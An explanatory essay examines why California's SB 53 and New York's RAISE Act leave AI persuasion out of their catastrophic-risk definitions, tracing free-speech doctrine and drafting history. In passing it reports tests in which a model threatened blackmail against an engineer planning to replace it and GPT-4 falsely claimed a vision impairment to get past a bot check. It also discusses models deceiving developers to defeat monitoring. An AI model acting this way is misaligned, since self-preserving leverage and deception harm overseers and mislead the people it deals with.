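# Free speech and the absence of persuasion from California's and New York's frontier AI laws

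## The omission and the free-speech rules that might explain it

California was the first American state to pass a law aimed specifically at the most capable AI models, and New York followed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025. New York lawmakers passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a heavily rewritten version on March 27, 2026. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

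Both laws cover frontier developers, which are companies that train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both put the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", and must publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. The definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore determines which risks these companies have to look for.

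AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives the definition. The definition requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same definition almost word for word.

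Neither list mentions persuasion, which means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, or manipulation. Manipulation ordinarily means influence that works by deception or by bypassing a person's judgment, though statutes define it in various ways. Both laws address deception, but their provisions on it don't concern models that change what the public thinks. "Theft by false pretense" is among the listed crimes, a model that deceives its own developer to defeat monitoring can trigger an incident report, and companies may not make misleading statements about their risks.

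Persuasion was a known concern at the time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation among its systemic risks. An obvious possible explanation for the omission from the California and New York laws is the First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech.

### Why persuasion is awkward to regulate

Much speech is meant to persuade, and the Constitution protects it even when the argument is bad, and often when it is false. The leading case on false speech is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). A member of a California water district board had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor, which was a crime under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005. The Supreme Court held the act invalid.

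Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the government's position that false statements have no constitutional value in themselves. He reasoned that if the state could punish this lie, it could draw up a list of subjects on which lying is a crime, and he saw no principle that would limit the list. The government also had to show a direct causal link between the lie and the injury, but it had produced no evidence that such claims lowered the public's regard for the medal. Finally, it had to show that no less restrictive remedy was available, and Kennedy identified two: ridicule, which Alvarez had already received, and a searchable database of real recipients.

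Both requirements would be obstacles to restricting AI persuasion. A slow shift in public opinion has many causes, so the causal link would be hard to show. Whether gentler remedies would be enough is more open to argument. Kennedy prefers to answer false speech with true speech, which worked against Alvarez's lie because it was public and reporters could check it. A chatbot talks to each user in private, so other people may not know there is anything to answer.

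Kennedy wrote for a plurality, so his reasoning bound lower courts less firmly than a majority's would have. But eight justices relied on his account of the exceptions in 2026, which gave it more weight. The exceptions are few and old, and include fraud, defamation, true threats, incitement (advocacy intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action) and speech integral to criminal conduct. Congress used the fraud exception to repair the Stolen Valor Act. The 2013 version punishes only lies told to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit (Hudson 2009, *United States v. Alvarez*, an encyclopedia entry since updated).

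If a chatbot talks a retiree into wiring money to an investment fund that does not exist, that is fraud, and a state may punish it. If it urges an armed crowd outside a courthouse to go in now, that is probably incitement. But if it spends a year persuading voters, with some good arguments and some bad statistics, that their state should end a vaccination program, no exception to free-speech protection clearly applies, even if many people later die.

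The statutory list fits this division between protected and unprotected speech fairly well. A model would commit extortion or theft by false pretense largely with words, and the First Amendment protects neither. A drafter trying to avoid First Amendment problems might have produced such a list, but so might one who simply wrote down serious crimes. The list still covers some speech, since expert help with a weapon usually takes the form of text. Both laws do exclude information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

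### Content, viewpoint and the newest ruling

Outside the exceptions, much depends on whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what the speech is about. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, illustrates this with street signs. The Supreme Court called one town's rule content-based because it restricted "political" signs more than "ideological" ones. The Court did not consider a city's restriction on signs advertising businesses located elsewhere to be content-based, because the rule depended on location, even though inspectors had to read the signs to apply it.

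A viewpoint-based rule goes further and favors one side of a question. Courts almost never uphold one. The latest example, the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), is unusually relevant here because it concerns speech whose whole purpose is to change someone. A Colorado law barred licensed counselors from any practice that attempts to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with clients, objected to applying the law to those conversations. Colorado replied that it was regulating treatment. The Court disagreed by eight votes to one, holding that calling speech treatment does not make it conduct and that the law let Chiles express one view and forbade the other. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the strictest test, and SCOTUSblog said they had strongly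 hinted that the ban would fail.

On this reasoning, a legislature could not make a ban on certain arguments constitutional by calling them a "capability" or a "technique". A rule about method might be more likely to survive a court challenge than one about message. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 appeals ruling that upheld a ban on distributing tools for breaking copy protection because the ban addressed what the code did, not what it expressed. A legislature might try to model a manipulation rule on that ban, but the rule would have to define manipulation without referring to what the user ends up believing.

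*Chiles* came too late to shape either statute. It was decided on March 31, 2026, four days after Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act and six months after SB 53 became law. Chiles and Alvarez were also both human speakers, so neither ruling settles how far the same protection extends to words a model generates.

### When the law makes a company speak

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to write reports and do not restrict what a model can say. If the laws also covered persuasion, the first legal question would be about the company's report on its chatbot, and the next would be about the chatbot's arguments.

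The First Amendment also restricts laws that compel speech. A public school, for example, cannot make a student recite the Pledge of Allegiance. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (2023) starts from that example and explains that the same principle can apply to plain facts if the law makes someone communicate them unwillingly. Compelled speech is nearly always content-based, since it changes what the speaker says. Courts are therefore suspicious of disclosure laws from the start, and whether one survives depends largely on which of three tests a court applies.

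Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws by default. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, and the town's rules about political signs failed it.

Courts apply a less strict test to commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. The Central Hudson test is named after a 1980 case in which New York had banned electric utilities from running advertisements that promoted the use of electricity. The government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. New York had a substantial interest in saving energy, but the utility won because a blanket ban was more extensive than necessary.

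The Zauderer test is the most lenient. It comes from a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a rule that lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" arrangements must tell clients they might still owe some costs. Under the test, a required commercial disclosure survives if it is purely factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to an adequate government interest and not unduly burdensome. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, courts have applied it to requirements including warnings about cigarettes and sugar and country-of-origin labels on meat.

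A safety report is not an advertisement, and courts disagree about how far commercial speech extends beyond advertising. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, made disclosure laws somewhat easier to defend in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a month before SB 53 became law. Oregon requires drug companies to report economic information about particular drugs, and the court held that these reports are commercial speech. It did not decide whether Central Hudson or Zauderer governs them. A frontier developer's report also concerns a product on the market, but a forecast of catastrophe is less clearly commercial than a price.

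Large developers must describe how they mitigate each kind of catastrophic risk and then do what they have described. If the laws had listed persuasion among those risks, developers would also have come under some pressure to make their models argue less well, at least on certain subjects. An opponent could call that an indirect restriction on speech.

### What happened to "uncontroversial"

Until 2018, courts usually reviewed factual disclosures by businesses under the lenient Zauderer test. That year, the Supreme Court decided *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*, commonly called *NIFLA*. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including centers that exist to discourage abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a number to call. Five justices found that the notice probably violated the First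 Amendment. They held that Zauderer did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote, is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

The word had mattered little before. Now a company could concede that a required statement was true and still argue that its subject was too contested for the lenient test to apply. Thomas tried to limit the ruling's reach by adding that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Later courts have had to work out how much these exceptions cover.

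Courts have ruled inconsistently on mandatory warnings and reports. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation because it did not force retailers to take sides in a heated political controversy. Yet courts have treated ordinary scientific disagreement about risk as enough to strike down cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law on social media companies' content-moderation reports. In another case it blocked a law that made online services report on risks to children and say how they would reduce them. The court treated those reports as noncommercial speech because companies had to "opine on" harmful content.

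Like that last law, SB 53 makes a company assess a danger and describe its response. Adding a persuasion clause would make the two laws similar in subject too. A company reporting on whether a model could sway voters improperly would have to say which kinds of influence are improper, and people who disagree about politics tend to disagree about that. A report on whether a model could help with nerve agents does not raise the same difficulty, although after the glyphosate ruling a company could still argue that catastrophic AI risk is a matter of scientific controversy. Sokhansanj and Arnold name SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the transparency laws that can face First Amendment scrutiny.

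In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court also rejected the clinic law's requirement that unlicensed centers announce that they were unlicensed, even assuming that *Zauderer* applied. A disclosure has to address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical", and the state bears the burden of proof. The legality of a disclosure rule on AI persuasion in 2025 would therefore have depended partly on how good the evidence was at the time.

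### Two free-speech explanations and their rivals

Free speech could explain the omission in two ways, and evidence for one need not support the other. The first is legal risk. Drafters may have left persuasion out because they expected to lose in court, or feared that one weak clause would attract a lawsuit against the whole act. The second is political caution. Drafters may have feared that opponents would call the law censorship, regardless of how a court might rule.

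If legal risk explains the omission, there should be some record of lawyers' concerns. A committee analysis that discussed compelled speech would support this explanation, as would an industry letter that cited *NIFLA*, or a draft that lost a persuasion clause soon after an adverse ruling. Evidence that drafters had first tried safer wording would be stronger, because they had alternatives to leaving persuasion out. They could have limited the clause to fraud-like deception, or had companies send the assessments to a state agency in confidence, as SB 53 already does with summaries of risk from a company's internal use of its models. The Congressional Research Service observes that public disclosures may chill speech more than disclosures to government. Confidentiality does not guarantee that a requirement will survive a legal challenge, however. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a rule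 that made charities give donor information to the state alone.

Political caution, by contrast, would follow elections, hearings and threats from Washington. It would appear in what sponsors and governors told reporters, and in objections that used the word "censorship". It should also affect passages that impose no duty on anyone. One of the legislative findings at the start of SB 53 lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk. Adding persuasion there would not have compelled any speech, so its absence looks slightly more like political caution, or lack of interest, than fear of a court challenge. The difference is only slight because challengers do search a law's background documents for signs that its real purpose was to steer speech.

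Four other explanations need no First Amendment at all.

The casualty and damage thresholds might explain the omission. A model that swings an election kills nobody and destroys no property. Even a market panic set off by a false rumor might not qualify, since New York's law does not count a fall in share value as property damage. Persuasion also works gradually, while the definition requires a single incident. These requirements explain much of the omission, but not why it extends to persuasion that kills. If a model talked a group of people into a massacre, the toll could pass 50 and the event might still fall outside the list. The explanation would be stronger if other lists with a casualty threshold also omitted persuasion and lists without one included it.

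Legislators in 2025 may have thought AI persuasion was a real concern but found the evidence that it could cause a catastrophe too thin. This explanation should be judged by the expert reports and testimony they had at the time, not by later research. It is weaker if persuasion was presented as a serious concern in those documents and the bill left it out anyway. It also overlaps with legal risk, because under both *Alvarez* and *NIFLA*, a state that cannot document the harm has more difficulty defending a law that regulates speech.

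Copying clearly helps explain New York's omission. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or else veto it, and that the compromise did replace much of it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, California's law is itself a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which also inspired the original RAISE Act. The two omissions are therefore not independent evidence. But copying cannot explain why the earliest of these bills' lists left persuasion out. Comparing the drafts would show whether anyone reconsidered the question along the way.

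Finally, legislators may have thought that other statutes already dealt with deception, such as fraud law, rules on election deepfakes (AI-made media that falsely show a candidate saying or doing something) and newer acts on companion chatbots. Cross-references to those statutes, or sponsors' remarks about leaving deception to them, would support this explanation. The definition in SB 53 weighs against it, because it lists murder, extortion and theft, which had long been crimes under other laws.

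The drafting record is the first place to look for most of this. For instance, a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 describes late amendments that folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and added the exemption for publicly available information. Risk lists from the European Union and from American AI companies' own safety policies offer another check, because the First Amendment does not restrict what either can include. If both included persuasion, the constitutional explanation would be stronger. If Europe included it and the companies did not, that would suggest political or commercial caution, since no court could strike down a company's voluntary policy. If nearly everyone left it out, thin evidence would be the simpler explanation. A legislative record that never mentions persuasion would be the hardest result to interpret,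 because it would look the same whether the drafters had quietly dropped the subject or had never thought of it.

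## California's SB 53: how its list of catastrophic risks was written

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, amended SB 53 seven times in 2025, mostly shortening its list of dangers. The list never named persuasion, but some of the deleted wording could have covered certain kinds of it.

### The enacted definition

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a harm only if it meets every part of the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk".

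A catastrophic risk under SB 53 must be both foreseeable and material. The danger must be that a frontier developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. The developer's activity need not be the only cause of the harm. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a property loss.

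That incident must involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or, without meaningful human oversight, committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

The definition covers a model that only helps a human with weapons, but it covers crimes and cyberattacks only when the model acts more or less alone. If a gang uses a chatbot to draft ransom demands, the gang commits extortion, but the crime clause does not apply because the model acted under human supervision. Much of the harm that people could do with AI therefore falls outside the definition.

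The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model outputs if it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Only the exclusion for public information concerns a model's words. Business groups asked for it in July 2025, as part of a complaint that the bill covered dangers that existed before advanced AI, though it looks like something a free-speech lawyer might also request.

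### The 2024 bill and the veto

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had a broader list. The February 2024 text covered models that could be used to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed autonomously, and it had an open-ended category for other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity. The bill would also have required more of developers. An early print, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a state Frontier Model Division to review their annual certifications.

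If a developer's model could persuade large numbers of people to do something deadly, the developer would have had to consider whether that threat belonged in the open-ended category. The text did not specify this, but the category could have included persuasion.

SB 1047's list of dangers already omitted persuasion in February 2024, months before a federal judge first blocked one of California's election-deepfake laws. The rulings against those laws therefore cannot explain the original omission. At most, they could have discouraged legislators from correcting it later.

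Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The long passages of his veto message that Assembly staff later reproduced contain no complaint about speech or the list of harms.

SB 53 did not bring back the open-ended category. By April 2025, it was a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on April 8, explains that employees could report a "critical risk". The term meant more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime committed by a model, or a model evading control.

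The analysis does not explain why the list was closed this time. The veto is one plausible reason, since an undefined category of grave threats is hard to support with evidence. Legal caution is another possible reason, because courts had by then ruled against several California speech laws, but nothing in the analysis suggests it.

The crime clause in this version was unusually wide, covering any violation of California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of that violation". Solicitation is a crime of persuasion: it means asking or urging someone to commit a crime. A model that, with little human involvement, talked a group of people into a massacre could have been covered. Among the drafts that committee staff described in 2025, this was the closest SB 53 came to covering persuasion, though it covered only persuasion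 to commit crimes, which the First Amendment mostly doesn't protect.

### The Working Group's three risks

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their final report, published in June 2025, they did not endorse a particular bill, but Wiener and his supporters based their case for SB 53 on the report.

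*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, quotes the report at length. The Working Group advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. It also described some risks as having "unclear but growing evidence", and the quoted passage lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

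Wiener repeated those three examples in a statement to the committee, and the bill's sponsors described them as "the risks that SB 53 aims to address". The examples also appear in the legislative findings at the start of the enacted law.

The Legislature took the three examples in SB 53's findings from an expert report that the governor had commissioned. Adding persuasion as a fourth would have meant departing from the document that gave the bill its authority. The omission could also suggest political caution, since naming persuasion in the findings would have imposed no duty on anyone, but borrowing is the simpler explanation.

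SB 53's list took its basic form from SB 1047, not from the Working Group. The weapons, cyberattacks, crimes and loss of control were all in SB 53 by April, two months before the group's final report. The report could still help explain why nobody expanded the list.

### Two rounds of cuts

On July 8, Wiener turned the whistleblower bill into a transparency bill that would require large developers to publish safety protocols and risk assessments. The new text split the definition in two. A "dangerous capability" was the ability to help with a weapon, to conduct or assist in a cyberattack, to commit certain crimes with limited human intervention, or to evade control. A "catastrophic risk" was a sufficiently large harm involving one of those capabilities.

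Soliciting a crime was no longer on the list. The crime clause now covered extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony". A week later, Wiener agreed to replace that last phrase with murder and assault, and to lower the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. A model that incited killers might still have been covered, though no longer explicitly, because California treats a person who encourages a murder as guilty of it.

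| Version of SB 53 | Deaths or serious injuries | Crimes by a model | How the harm must arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | More than 100 | Any Penal Code offense requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or aiding one | No limit to one incident |
| July 8 | More than 100 | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
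| July 17 | More than 50 | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| September 5, as enacted | More than 50 | Murder, assault, extortion, theft, with no meaningful human oversight | A single incident |

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups wanted an even narrower definition. In a letter quoted in the July analysis, they argued that listing both a "single incident" and a "scheme or course of conduct" was contradictory, and that the longer wording vastly expanded the bill. They asked Wiener to exclude blackmail, theft by deception, cyber threats, publicly available data and cases where a model's contribution was not material. They also objected to including a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack, since existing software can do that.

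Wiener's amendments of September 5 gave them part of what they wanted. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page that collects the bill's texts and analyses, shows the changes. Wiener struck "scheme, or course of conduct" and merged the "dangerous capability" list into the definition of catastrophic risk. He also removed assistance with cyberattacks and added the exclusions for public information and immaterial contributions. He kept extortion, theft and autonomous cyberattacks. The findings also became more tentative. The July text referred to "growing evidence" of catastrophic risks, while the final text refers only to "concern".

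Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" probably weakened the case for covering persuasion more than any other September change. A propaganda campaign is almost by definition a course of conduct, and is much harder to describe as one incident. But the trade groups said they opposed the phrase because it made the bill too broad. They did not discuss propaganda or free speech in their letter, and the phrase would also have covered a string of thefts or cyberattacks.

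The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, a week after the amendments, and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Democrats held large majorities in both chambers, but at least two Republicans, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, voted for the bill in the Assembly, according to the roll calls in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

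The Senate voted 37 to 0 for an earlier version of SB 53 on May 28, with all ten Republicans and 27 Democrats in favor, and later committee documents still list that vote on their first pages. At that point the bill dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, so the vote does not show that both parties accepted the reporting duties, which were added later. Three senators did not vote in May, so at least five of the eight who opposed the final bill had supported the narrower one.

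### What legislators read about persuasion

Before a California legislative committee votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis that explains the bill, gives background and quotes letters from supporters and opponents. The most revealing analysis of SB 53 is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on September 11, the day before the Assembly's final vote.

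Its account of how people might misuse frontier models begins with propaganda and misinformation, followed by cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The staff wrote that deepfakes had already been used in attempts to influence elections, and cited research suggesting that chatbots can be more persuasive than humans, particularly when they have personal information about the user. The staff also worried that people who form close bonds with flattering chatbots could become susceptible to "the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors".

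They then described a covert experiment on Reddit in which researchers deployed chatbots that posed as real people and tried to change users' minds on contentious subjects. One bot claimed to be a Black man and criticized the Black Lives Matter movement. The staff warned that such practices, at scale, "could undermine democratic institutions". They also quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, on the danger that people's beliefs might come to depend on which AI systems they talk to most.

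The passage is careless in places. It says that chatbots account for half of all internet activity, but that figure covers automated traffic of every kind. Its message is clear enough, though, and legislators had already seen almost the same passage in the July analysis. A Senate committee's analysis from March, reproduced by CalMatters, had gone further. After listing cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, it said that models could "possibly most acutely" be used for disinformation campaigns that destabilize the political process.

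Staff had raised persuasion with legislators in both chambers, but nothing in these analyses suggests that anyone proposed adding it to the bill.

Several pages after the Reddit experiment in the September analysis, the staff explained why the bill covers the risks it does. They quoted the Working Group's advice about marginal risk, set out the definition, and wrote that each item in it is a capability that would have required "expert-level knowledge" before frontier models existed. For example, they wrote, a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can explain how to make one. They added that a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, but a model can now write the code and find weaknesses to exploit.

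This reasoning fits weapons and cyberattacks well, but it fits murder, assault and extortion poorly, because people have always managed those without expertise. It also doesn't clearly rule out persuasion. A search engine cannot hold a private, tailored argument with each of a million people, and the staff had just cited research that chatbots can out-persuade humans. They also wrote that frontier models might "deceive users" in ways that earlier technologies could not, although the definition has no item for deceiving users. A skeptic could reply that advertising and social media had long accustomed people to mass persuasion, but the analysis contains neither that argument nor any other for leaving persuasion out.

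Judging by the committee's account, weak evidence doesn't convincingly explain why the bill leaves out persuasion either. The staff cited published research and a field experiment on persuasion. For biological weapons, which the bill covers, they relied mainly on a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got chatbots to suggest pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The bill also covers loss of control, even though the staff grouped it with the "less-established" risks.

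The kind of harm may matter more. The staff feared that persuasion could damage democracy and a shared sense of reality, but the bill's thresholds do not count such damage, however good the evidence is. The analysis never makes this connection, but this explanation fits the text better than the argument about expertise does.

The explanation may also be mundane. The list came from Wiener's 2024 bill, while committee staff wrote the background section. The staff may have surveyed AI risks in general and then defended the definition they were given, without comparing the two.

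### Silence about free speech

The privacy committee's two analyses and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis do not mention the First Amendment or compelled speech. In statements explaining the bill, quoted in the July and September analyses, Wiener discussed innovation, transparency, whistleblowers and the Working Group's three risks, but not persuasion or misinformation. The April document discusses speech only in connection with AI workers. Wiener praised their "freedom to speak their minds", and the sponsors complained about company agreements that forbid employees to disparage their employer.

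The timing explains some of this. A judiciary committee is the natural place to raise a constitutional objection, but both chambers' judiciary committees approved SB 53 before it required companies to publish anything about catastrophic risk. The Senate committee approved it on April 8 and the Assembly committee on July 1. Wiener added the duty to publish risk assessments on July 8, and LegiScan's record shows that the bill never returned to either committee.

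Industry groups did see the later versions, and they did not raise free speech either. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, came closest in July when it objected to "forced transparency". That phrase could introduce a compelled-speech argument, but the group went on to argue that the reports would expose business strategies and help attackers. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to the focus on large companies, the treatment of businesses that modify someone else's model, the protection of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties. The committee omitted parts of that letter when it printed it, but the printed text contains nothing about speech.

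These groups had reason to know the argument, since courts had blocked other California disclosure laws on First Amendment grounds. They may have chosen not to use it because lobbyists who are winning amendments gain little by threatening a lawsuit. The bill also contained no persuasion clause for them to attack, so we cannot infer from their silence how they would have reacted to one.

The committee analyses contain no record of a persuasion clause or of an objection to one. This counts against a simple version of the legal-risk explanation, in which Wiener drafted such a clause and removed it after someone objected. If fear of the First Amendment shaped the list, it probably did so before the first draft or in private conversations that the committee documents don't cover.

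### A vaccine campaign, tested against the definition

A hypothetical case in which persuasion kills people shows how much of the omission comes from the casualty threshold and how much from the list of covered conduct. Suppose a company that sells wellness products instructs a frontier model to win parents' trust and keep them talking, then leaves it unsupervised. The model starts raising doubts about the measles vaccine because they hold parents' attention. Over a year it chats privately with millions of parents, and 300,000 children go unvaccinated as a result. Measles spreads over the next two winters and kills 60 of those children.

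The outbreak's sixty deaths would exceed the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and children left with brain damage would add to the total. The outbreak would also be expensive, but hospital bills and school closures are probably not damage to "property".

Foreseeability and causation are arguable. If the developer's tests had shown that the model was very good at changing people's minds about medicine, such a disaster might have been foreseeable. The law requires only that the developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the deaths, which might be true even though the parents made their own decisions and the virus was the direct cause. To test this, investigators could compare parents who used the chatbot with similar parents who did not.

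The single-incident requirement is a serious problem. The campaign consists of millions of conversations, and the deaths occur in many places over two winters. A prosecutor could argue that one model following one instruction is one incident. The developer would answer that the Legislature deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" a week before the final vote, and a court would probably take the deletion seriously.

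The case involves none of the listed conduct. The model did not help anyone create or release a weapon. It acted without supervision, but it did not commit a cyberattack or any of the listed crimes. Persuading parents to refuse a vaccine is not murder or assault, and the model did not threaten anyone or take anything by fraud. It also did not evade control, because it did what the company asked.

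Even if the case met every other requirement, the developer could invoke the exclusion for public information, since anti-vaccine arguments are widely available online, often in the same words. The state might reply that the harm came from patient, personal persuasion rather than from any piece of information. The law's wording does not settle the question.

Small changes to the story would change the result. If the model had also sold the parents a fake substitute for the vaccine, it might have committed theft by false pretense, which is on the definition's list. If it had continued the campaign after its developer tried to stop it, it would have evaded control, which is also on the list. The list would cover the versions with a theft or an escape but not the original, even if the persuasion and the deaths were identical in all three.

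The earlier drafts of SB 53 would not have covered the original story either. The July wording solves the single-incident problem, but the harm would still have to fit a category on the list. April's broad crime clause would not have applied, because refusing a vaccine is not a crime that a model could solicit. Only SB 1047's open-ended category might have covered it. For a lawful but deadly campaign, the most important change was therefore the switch to a closed list, which came before July 2025.

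### Where deceptive speech does enter

Lies and threats do appear in SB 53, mostly where someone loses property or a developer loses control of its model. One example is extortion, which people usually commit with words. The committee's staff cited a test by Anthropic, an AI company that supported the bill, in which researchers let a model learn that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. The staff wrote in their July analysis that the model blackmailed the engineer, and more cautiously in the September version that it "indicated an intent" to do so. A real case would count as a catastrophic risk only if the harm could pass one of the law's thresholds.

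Theft by false pretense means obtaining property by lying. A model that cloned executives' voices and, without supervision, talked several banks into transferring $1.2 billion would probably fall under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, if the transfers formed a single incident. The model would rely mainly on persuasion, as in the vaccine campaign, but here the lies obtain money, so they are fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect.

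The law treats deception of the developer separately. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" if its model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The increased-risk condition was also added in September. The reporting duty applies even if no one has died or lost property, but it does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it.

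This rule covers only deception of the developer. The September analysis describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to get a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, it claimed to be a person with impaired vision. The rule would not apply if a model told that lie to a stranger outside a test.

SB 53 also restricts frontier developers' own speech by barring them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. In July, the trade groups asked that this rule apply only to intentional or reckless falsehoods. They did not cite the First Amendment, an obvious basis for the request because courts often require proof of intent or recklessness before the state can punish false speech. Wiener's September amendments instead exempted statements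 made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

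## New York's RAISE Act: from its own list to California's

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when California's SB 53 was still a whistleblower bill. The act's list of dangers was shorter than California's eventual list, and it also left out persuasion. Nine months later, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that replaced New York's list with California's.

### The list of June 2025

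The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, required large developers to guard against "critical harm". The act defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or "materially enabled".

The harm also had to come about in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acted "with no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Almost any serious crime in New York's Penal Law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence qualified. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.

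California's final list differs from this one in nearly every phrase.

| | New York, June 2025 | California, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, ignoring falls in share value |
| Timing | No limit to one incident | A single incident |
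| Weapons | Creating or using one | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one |
| Crimes by a model acting alone | Any Penal Law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or aiding one | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Cyberattacks | Only as one of those crimes | Named separately |
| Evading control | Not a separate route | Named separately |
| Publicly available information | No exclusion | Excluded |

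New York's list covered more persuasion than California's, though neither list mentioned it by name. Under New York's Penal Law, inciting a riot is a crime and intentionally causing a suicide is generally manslaughter. A chatbot that deliberately talked a hundred users into killing themselves could have met the June definition. California's list includes murder but not manslaughter or incitement.

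The June text would also have excluded the chatbot that talks parents out of measles vaccination, but for fewer reasons than SB 53 does. New York did not require a single incident, so a year of conversations followed by two winters of deaths could have counted. The 60 deaths would have fallen short of 100, though children left with serious injuries might have made up the difference. The chatbot would have been excluded because it committed no crime and did not help with a weapon. The slowness of persuasion therefore does not explain why it is absent from New York's list.

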